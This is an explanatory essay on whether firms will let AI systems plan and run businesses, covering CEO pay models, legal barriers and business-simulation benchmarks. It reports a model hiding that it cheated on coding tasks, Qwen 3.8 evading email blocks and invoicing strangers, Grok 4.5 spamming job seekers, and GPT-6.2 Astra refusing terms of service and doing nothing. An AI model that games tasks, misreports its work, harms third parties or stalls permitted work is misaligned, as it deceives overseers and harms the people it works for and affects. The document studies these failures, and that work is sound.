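A goal can be broad without being the system's own. The factory might pay for one system that handles purchasing, production and prices together, since it could find that a discount on one model would use up surplus frames. If the owners then decided to stop making bicycles, a system that pursues the factory's goals would cancel the orders, while one with its own goal of keeping the factory supplied would have a reason to delay the closure or hide it from suppliers. Hardly anyone would pay extra for the second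 system. There may be exceptions, such as two firms that want a joint agent that neither can later make abandon their agreement.

The economic argument therefore gives firms a strong reason to build systems that act, a fairly strong reason to build systems that plan far ahead, and almost no reason to want systems with broad goals of their own. Firms might still get such systems as a side effect of buying the cheapest one that works, as with the flammable tables in Carlsmith's example.

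*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. Its online supplement cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, hid it. The case shows that training can produce behaviour that neither users nor the developer wanted. It is much weaker evidence of a broad, lasting goal, because the cheating only helped the model pass the task at hand.

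## The chief executive's job as the test case

The bicycle factory could let a program place its orders and still leave strategy to a person. The chief executive's job is a test of whether firms would hand over strategy too. Much of the job isn't planning, but the part that is involves choosing what the company should aim for, dividing money and people between projects, and adapting for years as markets, laws and rivals change. Few other jobs combine all of this, which is why Gates asked researchers about a "CEO AI" and Carlsmith used a chief executive's planning as his example of work that a firm might split between several systems.

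### Thirty-seven meetings a week

In 2006 Porter and Nohria, two professors at Harvard Business School, began recording how chief executives spend their time. In *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), they note that no other executive has to deal with all of a company's constituencies, from shareholders and staff to governments and the media. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How CEOs manage time*, the 27 people in the study ran companies with an average revenue of $13.1 billion. Their assistants logged their time in 15-minute blocks, day and night, for three months.

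The chief executives averaged 37 meetings a week, which took up 72% of their working time (Fortune China, 2018). They spent 61% of their time face to face with other people. They spent 43% of it on the agenda they had set for the quarter, 36% on reacting to events and 11% on routine duties such as board meetings and earnings calls. The sample was small, and everyone in it had attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives. BloombergQuint compares the study with Henry Mintzberg's observations of five chief executives in 1967 and 1968, and points out that neither sample was random.

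A chief executive's work can be roughly divided by the abilities it requires, though Porter and Nohria didn't do this. Some of it is analysis and allocation, such as deciding which division gets the money for a new plant or whether to buy a rival. This is planning in the ordinary sense, and AI systems are improving at it, but it may take years to find out that a new plant was a mistake.

A chief executive also has to negotiate and persuade, for example to talk a union out of a strike or a bank into a loan. Language models can already be persuasive. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported on short online debates with strangers in which GPT-4 was given a few personal facts about its opponent. When one side was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 in 64% of cases. A union leader who has dealt with a company for ten years is harder to persuade, and may refuse to negotiate with software at all.

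The rest of the job is bearing responsibility and being trusted. When a company's product injures people, the public expects somebody to apologise and perhaps resign. A machine could write the apology, but it has no career to lose. Better AI won't necessarily solve this, because success depends on what other people will accept.

The 72% spent in meetings doesn't measure how much of the job only a person can do. Associations Now (2018) quotes Porter and Nohria as saying that chief executives must see each constituency to give direction, win support and gather information. A system that could read every sales report and customer complaint would need fewer meetings to find out what was going on, but it would miss things that people tell a boss they trust and wouldn't put in writing.

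### What the decisions are worth

Suppose a firm is worth $50 billion and pays its chief executive $20 million a year. *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) reports that chief executives' pay at the 500 largest US firms was about 0.5% of earnings from 1992 to 2003. At that rate, the firm earns $4 billion a year, or 8% of its value. If earnings stay level and investors discount future earnings at 8% a year, a lasting change of $1 in yearly earnings changes the firm's value by $1/0.08 = $12.50.

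| Change | Effect per year | Capital value if it lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|
| The firm stops paying the salary | +$20 million | +$250 million |
| Earnings rise by 0.016% | +$0.64 million | +$8 million |
| Earnings fall by 0.5% | −$20 million | −$250 million |
| Earnings rise by 1% | +$40 million | +$500 million |
| Earnings fall by 5% | −$200 million | −$2.5 billion |

Replacing the chief executive with a machine would save the executive's salary, minus the machine's running costs. A fall in earnings of more than 0.5% would cancel that saving.

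How likely a change of that size is depends on how much chief executives differ. Gabaix and Landier assume that an executive of talent T changes a firm's earnings as follows:

new earnings = old earnings × (1 + C × T)

The constant C represents how much talent matters. The same talent is worth more in a larger firm, so in the model the best executives run the largest firms and earn the most. When talent is inferred from pay, the differences at the top are tiny. Replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise a firm's value by only 0.016%.

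For the firm in the example, that is $8 million. This is a capital value, but in the version of the model that uses a firm's full market value, one year's work produces all of it, because good decisions that year slightly raise earnings in every later year. The $8 million should therefore be compared with one year's salary, $20 million, rather than with $250 million, the present value of paying that salary for ever. On these figures, a firm with the 250th best chief executive would gain more by replacing them with an equally good machine that cost nothing than by hiring the best human at the same salary.

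That result depends on inferring talent from pay, which makes sense only if firms compete for executives and pay them what they are worth. Some economists think executives use their influence over boards to overpay themselves. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, tested the model on later years. They found that when firms' value fell by 17% in 2007–2009, pay fell by 28%, and when value rose by 19% in 2009–2011, pay rose by 22%. This supports the link between pay and firm size but doesn't measure anyone's talent directly.

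The model also compares only people at the top of the profession. Choosing somebody from outside that group can matter far more. In 2007 Morten Bennedsen and colleagues studied Danish firms whose chief executive was leaving. Firms were more likely to pass to a family member if the departing executive's first child was a boy, and the child's sex has no other obvious effect on profits, so the researchers could separate the successor's effect from that of the firm's circumstances. Appointing a family member lowered operating profit as a share of assets by at least four percentage points. In a later study, Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon found that profits fell when a chief executive was in hospital, but not in the same way when other senior executives were.

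Most Danish firms are small, and one person can do more good or harm in them than in a company with 100,000 employees. But if the firm in the example had assets of $50 billion, a loss a tenth as large, relative to assets, as the one in the family firms would cost it $200 million a year, ten times the salary. A machine might be much better or much worse than top human executives, who differ little from one another, and then the quality of its decisions would matter much more than the salary. An extra 1% chance each year of a blunder that destroys a fifth of the company would cost $100 million a year on average.

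A firm can also get better decisions while keeping its chief executive. If a machine's advice would raise earnings by 1%, a human chief executive who followed it would bring in the same $40 million. Removing that person would add at most $20 million more, plus any gain from quicker decisions. A large company therefore has a strong reason to buy a machine that plans well, but a much weaker one to remove its chief executive.

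### Ten million other managers

Chief executives' work is a small part of the market for automated management. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 211,000 chief executives in May 2023, with an average wage of about $259,000, for a total of roughly $55 billion a year. It counted 10.5 million people in all management occupations, with an average wage of about $138,000, for a total of around $1.4 trillion. These figures understate pay at the top because they leave out share options and most bonuses, but the difference in scale is clear. Automating a tenth of all managers' work would be worth about $140 billion a year in wages, more than twice chief executives' total wages.

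Much of this work also produces results sooner. A warehouse manager who schedules shifts badly finds out within a week, so a firm can test a machine in the role and give the job back to a person if the results are poor. A developer could sell the same system to thousands of warehouses. The incentive claim would hold for a large share of managerial work even if no listed company ever had an artificial chief executive.

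### Natural persons only

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every member of a company's board to be a human being. Its statute doesn't explicitly require this of officers such as the chief executive, so a board could let software make most of a chief executive's decisions. But software isn't a legal person, so it can't sign an employment contract, owe duties to shareholders or pay damages. The board would still be responsible for how the company was run.

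The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one of a company's directors to be a natural person, but the others can be companies. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban corporate directors, with exceptions, but ministers had still not brought the ban into force ten years later. Software can't be a director with or without the ban. British directors must also exercise independent judgement, so a director who approved whatever a machine proposed would risk breaking the law.

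Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, suggested a way round such rules in the mid-2010s. It uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American form of business that doesn't need a board:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member, which is the equivalent of an owner.
2. The operating agreement, the contract that governs the LLC, commits it to doing whatever a certain program decides.
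3. The person transfers property to the LLC and then resigns as a member.
4. The LLC can still own property and make contracts, and the program now controls it.

The third step is doubtful because many states' laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that an operating agreement can override this in some states, but the lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts were unlikely to read the statutes that way. The owners of an ordinary firm would also have little reason to take this route, since they want to keep both the profits and the power to switch the program off.

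Personal liability is a more practical obstacle. The chief executive of a company listed in the US must certify its accounts, and can go to prison for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying false ones. A company could appoint a person to sign while a machine made the decisions, but anyone facing prison for a machine's mistakes would want to check its work. That would push the firm back towards using the machine as an adviser, and human review would slow its decisions.

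Boards and executives would also have to approve the change, and few people volunteer to abolish their own jobs. They are more willing to accept help. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that boards use AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. Shareholders could insist on more, but they would first need evidence from a comparable company that had already tried it. A buyer of a whole company doesn't have to persuade its managers, so the first serious attempts are more likely to come from new owners than from existing boards.

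### The public case for replacing executives

Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, argues in The Ideas Letter's *Automate the C-Suite* that executives' jobs "should be done by machines". He draws on the history of optimisation, the mathematics of choosing whatever scores highest on a single measure, and says that modern economics and machine learning both grew out of it. Companies already run on such a measure, profit, and machines now make decisions of this kind. He sees no clear boundary between the work of somebody who fills in spreadsheets and that of the chief executive who reads them, so automation has no natural stopping point between the two. Yet companies, he concludes, are adopting AI in a way that exempts the people at the top.

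Weatherby adds that he isn't making a policy proposal and doesn't expect chief executives to disappear. His argument is stronger on why executives escape automation than on whether a machine could replace them. Profit isn't a complete instruction, because somebody has to decide over how many years to count it, how much risk to take, and whether to keep a loss-making factory open in a town that depends on it. Weatherby himself quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off".

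Several serving chief executives have said that AI could do their jobs. Sundar Pichai of Google thinks that a chief executive's work may one day be fairly easy for AI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in Fortune. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, head of the payments company Klarna, said that AI can do all jobs, including his own. In a survey of 500 chief executives by the online learning company edX, 49% thought that AI should automate most or all of their job functions. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, answering "absolutely not" when asked whether AI could take his job. All four companies sell AI, use it heavily or teach people about it, so these opinions are weak evidence about what AI can do. The survey suggests that executives' self-interest is a weaker barrier to automation than one might expect, though approving of automation in a survey does not commit them to adopting it.

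Sam Altman of OpenAI has changed his mind about whether people want an AI chief executive. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2025) quotes him in November 2025 saying "shame on me" if OpenAI wasn't the first big company to have one. The following February, Angelo (2026) reported Altman's prediction that superintelligence would eventually do the job better than any executive, "certainly me". By the summer, The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* reports, he said that people want to know who is responsible for a company's decisions and "don't really want an AI CEO". He also said that AI still struggles badly with a kind of judgement that people are very good at.

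Altman can believe without contradiction that a machine will one day make better decisions and that customers and investors will still want a person in charge. Sandle (2026), in *Who should lead in the age of AI?*, makes a similar point about Canadians, who are cautious about AI executives. He writes that using AI to improve decisions is likely to be widely accepted, but that replacing executives completely could harm a company's reputation more than it helps efficiency. This risk may be smaller for a firm that sells software to other firms than for a bank or an airline, whose customers need to trust it.

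Others argue for replacing executives as a matter of fairness. TechRadar's *It allows workers to experiment with the same logic* describes developers who reportedly lost their jobs to an "AI transformation" and responded by building an AI meant to replace the chief executive. If a company justifies layoffs by the cost of labour, the developers can fairly ask why its most expensive employee should be exempt. But at the firm in the example, the chief executive's salary is 0.5% of earnings, so cutting it would save a lot for a single job but little relative to the company's earnings.

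### Skyfall buys some companies

In 2022 the Chinese gaming company NetDragon Websoft appointed a virtual executive called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary, but the title alone doesn't show who makes the decisions. Skyfall AI, a start-up based in San Francisco and Toronto, proposed a more demanding test in July 2026. Its founders had built Maluuba, a deep learning company that Microsoft bought in 2017.

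Skyfall planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business, put an AI in charge and double the revenue within six months. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while people signed the acquisition papers, set up the bank accounts and filed the taxes. This division fits the law, because people keep the tasks that require a legal person. Skyfall wanted a business run by its owner or by up to five workers, who would receive a "generous departure package". Skyfall's chief executive, Sam Pasupalak, conceded in BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) that AI can't replicate some human skills, such as managing relationships within a business.

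It makes economic sense to start by automating the management of small businesses. A manager paid $100,000 a year costs a $1 million business 10% of its value annually, while a chief executive's $20 million salary costs a $50 billion firm 0.04%. In a very small business, a machine can therefore make somewhat worse decisions than the manager and still save the owner money.

On 9 November 2026 Skyfall introduced the system, called Steve, and announced that it was already running three businesses. Skyfall AI describes a model written in code that relates a business's customers, product use, revenue and costs. Steve uses it to simulate and compare possible actions, such as a cheap advertising campaign that attracts many visitors and one aimed at likely buyers. Each proposal can include a forecast, which Steve later compares with the result to correct the model. This is planning in the same sense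 as in the example of the shop deciding when to advertise.

Before Steve acts, a separate program checks the decision against the owner's rules. The program can allow the action, allow it and notify the owner, ask for approval, or block it. For example, an owner might let Steve refund up to $30 without asking. The owner also sets the business's aims and makes the critical decisions. So although Skyfall calls Steve "the world's first AI CEO", Steve's work is closer to that of a chief operating officer, who runs the business from day to day.

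The early results are mixed. Monthly revenue at the first business rose by 127.7% over the last quarter, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. Skyfall says only that Steve had been in charge for more than two months, so some of that growth may have come before Steve took over. Revenue at the second business was still 3% below its level at the time of purchase, although Skyfall says that it has stabilised after declining for five years. Steve had been running the third for only a week. Higher revenue also doesn't necessarily mean higher profit, since a new owner can often raise revenue by spending more on advertising.

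UNLEASH (2026), a publication about human resources, had objected in July that even a success would prove little. If an AI doubled the revenue of a small software firm, that would only show that running such a firm "was mostly administration all along". This may be true, but people pay for administration, so a machine that does it well has a market. UNLEASH raises a more serious objection when it asks what Kaheer Suleman, Skyfall's chief technology officer, meant by saying that people should always remain responsible "in some capacity". Somebody who bears the consequences of decisions without making them has little chance to learn from them, and may not know enough to step in when the machine goes wrong.

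Like Skyfall, Rocketable buys software businesses to replace their staff with AI agents. In the company's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, its founder says that current models are intelligent enough for most jobs in a software company, but that the tools to replace the whole staff don't yet exist. Among other things, the agents would need a common goal and training in how to allocate resources, two of the main things a chief executive provides.

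Skyfall has set aside another $2 million to buy five more start-ups. Eight businesses would be a small sample, and Skyfall chooses which ones to buy. A more convincing test would be to buy more businesses that are similar to each other, randomly choose which ones Steve runs and which keep a human manager, and compare their profits after a few years.

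## What happened when AI systems ran companies

Comparing the businesses that Steve runs with similar ones run by people would take years. Researchers can get results faster from simulated companies, because they can restart the same company as often as they like, put a different model in charge each time and let it go bankrupt without hurting anyone. Several groups built such simulations in 2026, and a few start-ups gave models real money to trade with. The best models have made large profits in simulation, but the real businesses have mostly lost money.

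### Five hundred days at NovaMind

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), one of the most detailed simulations, came from Princeton in June 2026. It put 16 language models in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. Each model started with $1 million and no customers, and its score was the cash it had left after 500 simulated days. If the cash fell below zero, the company was bankrupt and the run ended.

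A model ran NovaMind through 34 tools, which let it do things such as set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers. It could search a database of orders, payments and complaints, and write its own programs to combine the tools. At the start of each simulated week, the harness erased the record of the model's earlier actions and kept only a memory file the model had written.

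The customers fall into 26 groups, and the quality each customer requires depends on the price. For example, a customer might require a quality of at least 50 at $12 a month but 70 at $25. If the product's quality is 60, this customer will pay $12 but not $25. The model can't look up these requirements, so it has to infer them from who subscribes, who cancels and what people post on a simulated social network.

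Many decisions take weeks to show results. Development and advertising cost money immediately, but customers pay monthly and research projects take an uncertain time to finish. A competitor also keeps raising customers' expectations, partly by copying NovaMind's improvements. If NovaMind has improved its product by 10 points of quality for all customers, the competitor's next move can raise expectations by 2 to 5 points. Improvements aimed at a single group of customers are harder to copy.

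Every model had three attempts. The table shows seven of the 16.

| Model | Cash at the end of its best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | None (bankrupt on day 59) | 3 |

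Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished with more than they started with, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The owner of a real company gets only one attempt, so ranking models by their best run makes erratic models look better than they are. A model that goes bankrupt two times in three still has about a 70% chance of surviving at least one of three attempts.

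### Forecasts, targets and contingency plans

Chen and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with weaker models to find out what the better runs had in common. Every week, each model had to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. In the early weeks, when most companies were still in business, the two stronger models made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20.

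They also spent their money more effectively. Each customer group responds best to one advertising channel, which the model has to infer from past results. Choosing at random would put 20% of the budget into the best channel. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 put in more than that, and the three weaker models put in less. The competitor is slow to copy improvements made for particular customer groups. Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on these improvements, Claude Opus 4.8 spent 51%, and Grok 4.20 spent 11%.

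Some of the programs the models wrote are clear cases of planning. On day 231, Claude Opus 4.8 used past payments to work out which customers were likely to leave. Among long-standing customers, 71% on one subscription plan had cancelled when their payment came due, compared with 3% on another. It used these rates to estimate the next week's income. On day 469, Claude Fable 5 compared how much cash it would end up with if more or fewer customers kept paying, and planned how to cut costs if too many left.

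These comparisons cover only a few models, so they can't show that forecasting or targeted spending caused the profits. The measure of contingency planning is especially crude, since it counts how often a model wrote the word "if".

The three profitable models ran their companies differently. Claude Fable 5 kept a fairly small group of customers until the last week. GPT-5.6 Sol grew quickly, then let its customers go and had none left by day 420. Claude Opus 4.8 had lost all of its customers by the middle of the simulation and relied on its savings. Since only cash on day 500 counts, it makes sense to run the business down towards the end, just as the shop with three periods left on its lease should stop advertising near the end. Losing every customer by halfway is harder to justify. A real owner would also want customers on day 501, so cash on day 500 would be the wrong objective to give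 a model running a real company.

### The program that beat every model

Chen and colleagues also wrote a program that runs NovaMind by fixed rules, without a language model. It ended with $15.8 million, more than any model in any run. The program sets prices of $12, $25 and $55 a month at the start and never changes them. It sells to one customer group, spending $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to it. Each week it adjusts its computing capacity to recent use. If its cash falls to $100,000, it stops all development and advertising until it has more. It does no market research and never checks social media.

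The models had a simple way to make more money and either didn't find it or didn't stick to it. NovaMind can earn $15 million by choosing a good market, investing heavily in it and carrying on while the returns are slow to arrive, without brilliant strategy or constant adjustment.

But the program had two advantages that no chief executive has. Chen and colleagues ran 24 versions of its rules for the full 500 days and kept the best one, using the same random seed (the number that fixes a simulation's chance events) as in the models' runs. The program also knew the best advertising channel from the start. Most of its planning therefore happened before its official run, much as Stockfish did its searches before the chess network trained on them played its games. The result doesn't show that fixed rules would beat a language model in a market where nobody had tested the rules beforehand.

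Chen and colleagues estimate that a perfectly run NovaMind could end with about $2.2 billion, many times the best result. They call the estimate loose, and it is probably far too high. It assumes that the company wins and keeps customers in all 26 groups while spending $40,000 a day on general development alone. At that rate, the starting $1 million would run out after 25 days, before the first monthly payments came in.

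They also tried a 50-day version, in which no model ended with more money than it started with. They take this as a sign that models struggle even with short-term goals. Another explanation is that 50 days is too short for much of the investment to pay off. In its best 500-day run, Claude Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 on day 30.

The software around the model, called the harness, made a large difference. Chen and colleagues used a simple harness for most runs, but also tested Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the harnesses that their developers sell to programmers. Both models took fewer steps per simulated day and earned less than they did in the simple harness. Chen and colleagues suspect that those products' standing instructions, which are about writing software, caused this. A poor result on CEO-Bench may therefore come partly from a poor harness, and a firm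 could improve its AI manager by changing the harness, without waiting for a better model.

### Eight firms in one market

*CEO ARENA* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) made the models compete with one another, whereas the competitor in CEO-Bench is part of the simulator. Eight firms, each run by a different model, sell similar products in the same market for 500 days. Each firm starts with $500,000 in cash. The models set prices, order stock, advertise, invest in new products and bid for large contracts, and can change their decisions once a week.

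Yan and colleagues first ran a market with all eight models. They then reran it, replacing one model at a time with a fixed-rule program, to compare each model with the program in the same position. Using three random seeds for each setup produced 27 markets and 216 results for individual firms.

GPT-6 Astra gained an average of $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. The fixed-rule program lost $47,000, and the other five models lost between $115,000 and $435,000. Two thirds of the firms lost money, though only 16 of the 216 went bankrupt. Qwen 3.8 Max's small profit isn't reliable, since it turned into a loss in some of the repeated runs.

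Three models beat this program, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had lost to the CEO-Bench program. One likely reason is that Yan and colleagues chose their program's rules using 75 separate simulations, so the rules weren't fitted to the markets used in the test. This supports the suspicion that hindsight helped the CEO-Bench program, though the two simulations are too different to compare directly.

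*CEO Arena* also measures how a better manager at one firm affects the others. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the program, its own firm did $132,000 better on average, but its seven rivals together did $221,000 worse. GPT-6 Astra improved its firm's result by $116,000, and its rivals together did $350,000 better, largely because they spent less. If most capable models affect their rivals as GPT-5.6 Sol did, each firm that buys one will give its rivals a reason to buy one too, even if the industry earns less overall. But Yan and colleagues tested each replacement with only three seeds, and GPT-5.6 Sol's effect on the whole market was positive in one of them.

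### Bad clients and vending machines

*CEO-Bench* and *CEO Arena* both reward finding the right strategy. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether models keep to a strategy once they have found it. A model spends a simulated year running a small firm with eight employees and $200,000, accepting contracts and assigning employees to them. About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the firm accepts a contract from one of them, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet.

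A model can recognise these clients by their record of failed contracts, but it has access only to its last 20 turns and the notes it has written. Three of the 12 models ended with more than $1 million on average: Claude Opus 4.6 with $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4. Seven finished below the starting sum. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and kept a list of clients to avoid, though it once accepted a contract from a client on that list.

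How much a model remembers has a large and unpredictable effect on its performance. When He and colleagues let models remember 30 turns instead of 20, the average result of GPT-5.4 Mini rose by 123%. With the same change, GPT-5.4 completed more than 60% less work because it took fewer actions per turn. A ranking of models could therefore be quite different under another memory setting.

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the San Francisco research start-up Andon Labs, simulates a much simpler business. A model gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers overcharge or switch products, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds.

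By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs says the best models used their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and were good at getting low prices. Chen and colleagues criticise the original version of the test because a language model played the suppliers and could reward promises that no real supplier would believe.

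The rankings differ between tests. Claude Fable 5 led CEO-Bench but averaged only about $5,700 in Vending-Bench 2. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged roughly twice that, but finished CEO-Bench with almost no money. A firm that wanted an AI manager therefore couldn't simply pick the model that scored best in a simulation of a different business.

### From an office fridge to a café

In Project Vend, a 2025 test by Anthropic and Andon Labs, Claude ran a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* sums up the outcome as bad deals and an identity crisis. By Anthropic's account, Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and passed up $100 for soft drinks that were available online for $15. At one point, Claude told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer.

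Anthropic reported that newer models and better tools made loss-making weeks rare in a second phase. But customers could still talk the system into terrible decisions. Andon Labs also helped install an AI-run vending machine for the Wall Street Journal. The machine went bankrupt after the newspaper's reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

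Andon Labs then signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells games, paperbacks, soap dispensers and a few snacks. By September, Luna had $60,000 left, a loss of about $8,000 a month. Revenue was far below the cost of running the model. A reporter who visited on a sunny afternoon found no other customers.

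How much Luna manages is debatable. Slashdot quotes the shop's clerk as saying "It's almost like I'm running the store" and comparing the AI to something with a checklist. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to pick it up. He still calls it a decent manager and likes its flexibility when staff need time off.

In August, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). YC-Bench tests for the same weakness, which in this case affected a person's job.

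Andon Labs also has an agent called Mona running a café in Stockholm. The café's main problem is that it has hardly any customers. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model costs as much as the café takes in, or more. This is weak evidence against AI managers, because a human manager would probably cost more. If nine customers spend $7 each, the café takes in $63, which wouldn't pay for even half a day of a manager's time.

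Neither business is a good test of whether AI can manage a shop. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to advertise Andon Labs. The company gains from publicity even when the shop loses money, and it has since begun to offer other firms Pion, the software it uses to run its businesses. A shop run as an experiment may also attract visitors who would rather trick the manager than buy anything.

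### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, compared three recent models using real money. Each model started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and had to think of its own products. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that every business had a bank account, a card, a website and email. The models were not allowed to contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something that customers couldn't get from a chatbot. The businesses ran for 77 hours, in principle without human help.

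| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

None of the 15 businesses made a profit, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent just $65 on advertising for each business. It would not agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses, and it asked for human help 21 times. It turned away willing buyers because it interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly.

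Claude Fable 5.2 ran five businesses, including one that sold energy reports builders need for permits and another that sold printed funeral programmes. The business that lost the least was a shop that made no sales. The funeral business earned $338 from two sales but lost $503, so it must have spent about $840.

Claude Fable 5.2 may have been closer to breaking even than these losses suggest. It turned 1.7% of the clicks on its adverts into sales, and Faisal gives about 4% as typical for websites that people run. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640 instead of $698. Its five businesses spent about $1,710 in total, so they would have lost only about $14 each if the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. The real losses would have been larger, because the published results leave out the cost of running the models.

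The contest also lasted only 77 hours. A new business has to pay for its website and first adverts immediately, while reputation and repeat customers take months to build. Most businesses that people start would also make a loss in that time. MMM-Bench is therefore better evidence of how the models behave than of whether they could run a profitable company.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a rougher trial by a small company, which gave seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer and 72 hours, and told them to make as much money as they could. Their only revenue was $5 that one model paid itself. The models spent about $360 of their combined $2,100, and running them cost another $2,800.

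Two of the models caused trouble for other people. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and repeatedly sent them offers to rewrite their CVs. Qwen 3.8 emailed programmers about a code-checking service until the email companies blocked it. It then used a payment company to send 50 invoices, worth $12,350, to people who had never ordered anything. Its reasoning described this as "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs stopped both models and cancelled the invoices. The trial can't rank the models because each ran only once, with hardly any rules, but it shows that it is a bad idea to instruct a model only to make money.

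### Not trying and trying badly

A company can lose money because its manager makes poor decisions or because the manager doesn't use the ability it has. An owner who wants to fix the problem needs to know which. Everitt and colleagues drew the same distinction in their block-building tests.

In some YC-Bench runs, models appeared to have abilities they didn't use. Early in one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether its staff could meet a deadline, and a rule to take one contract at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four contracts without checking any of them. Grok 4.20 noted that it had one month's money left, but carried on as before and left one contract unfinished for 81 days. The YC-Bench paper, by He and colleagues, describes this as a gap between reasoning and action.

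The standing instructions for YC-Bench told every model to "run multiple tasks concurrently when possible". Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged about seven contracts at once, may have been following that instruction instead of its own better rule, so the case against it is weaker than it looks. This explanation does not apply to Grok 4.20.

In the Bottleneck Labs trial, almost every model spent most of its time paused, and one stopped for more than 40 hours in a row, over half the time available. Pausing can make sense while a business waits for replies, but a person who stopped for that long would not seem to care much about making money.

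Qwen 3.8, by contrast, was clearly pursuing a goal. When the email companies blocked it, it found another way to reach the same people. But nobody paid, and its efforts imposed on strangers. Claude Fable 5.2 also worked hard at selling, but it spent too much on adverts and converted too few clicks. Better judgement would help both models, but only Qwen 3.8 also needed firm limits on what it could do.

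GPT-6.2 Astra is the hardest to classify. It calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, and a business that spent nothing would have beaten all 15. By that measure, it pursued profit better than its rivals. But 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' view that Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data. A manager who assumes that nobody will buy, and so never tries to sell, cannot discover whether the assumption is wrong. Astra also refused to accept terms of service, which suggests a third explanation, that training had made it put caution ahead of profit. A firm might value such caution in its accounts department, but not in a business that still needs its first customer.

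Researchers could separate these explanations by applying Everitt and colleagues' method to a simulated company. They would test a model's forecasting, pricing and negotiating separately, then calculate what it would have earned by using those skills throughout. If the calculated profit were much higher than the actual profit, the model would need a better harness or different training more than greater ability.

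### The missing human manager

CEO-Bench, YC-Bench and CEO Arena compare models with fixed programs and with one another, but not with people, so it is unclear whether $12.6 million is a good result for NovaMind. An experienced manager might earn three times as much or go bankrupt in the first year. The 4% conversion rate in MMM-Bench is a rough comparison at best, because it is an average for established websites rather than the result of people given the same 77 hours to build one.

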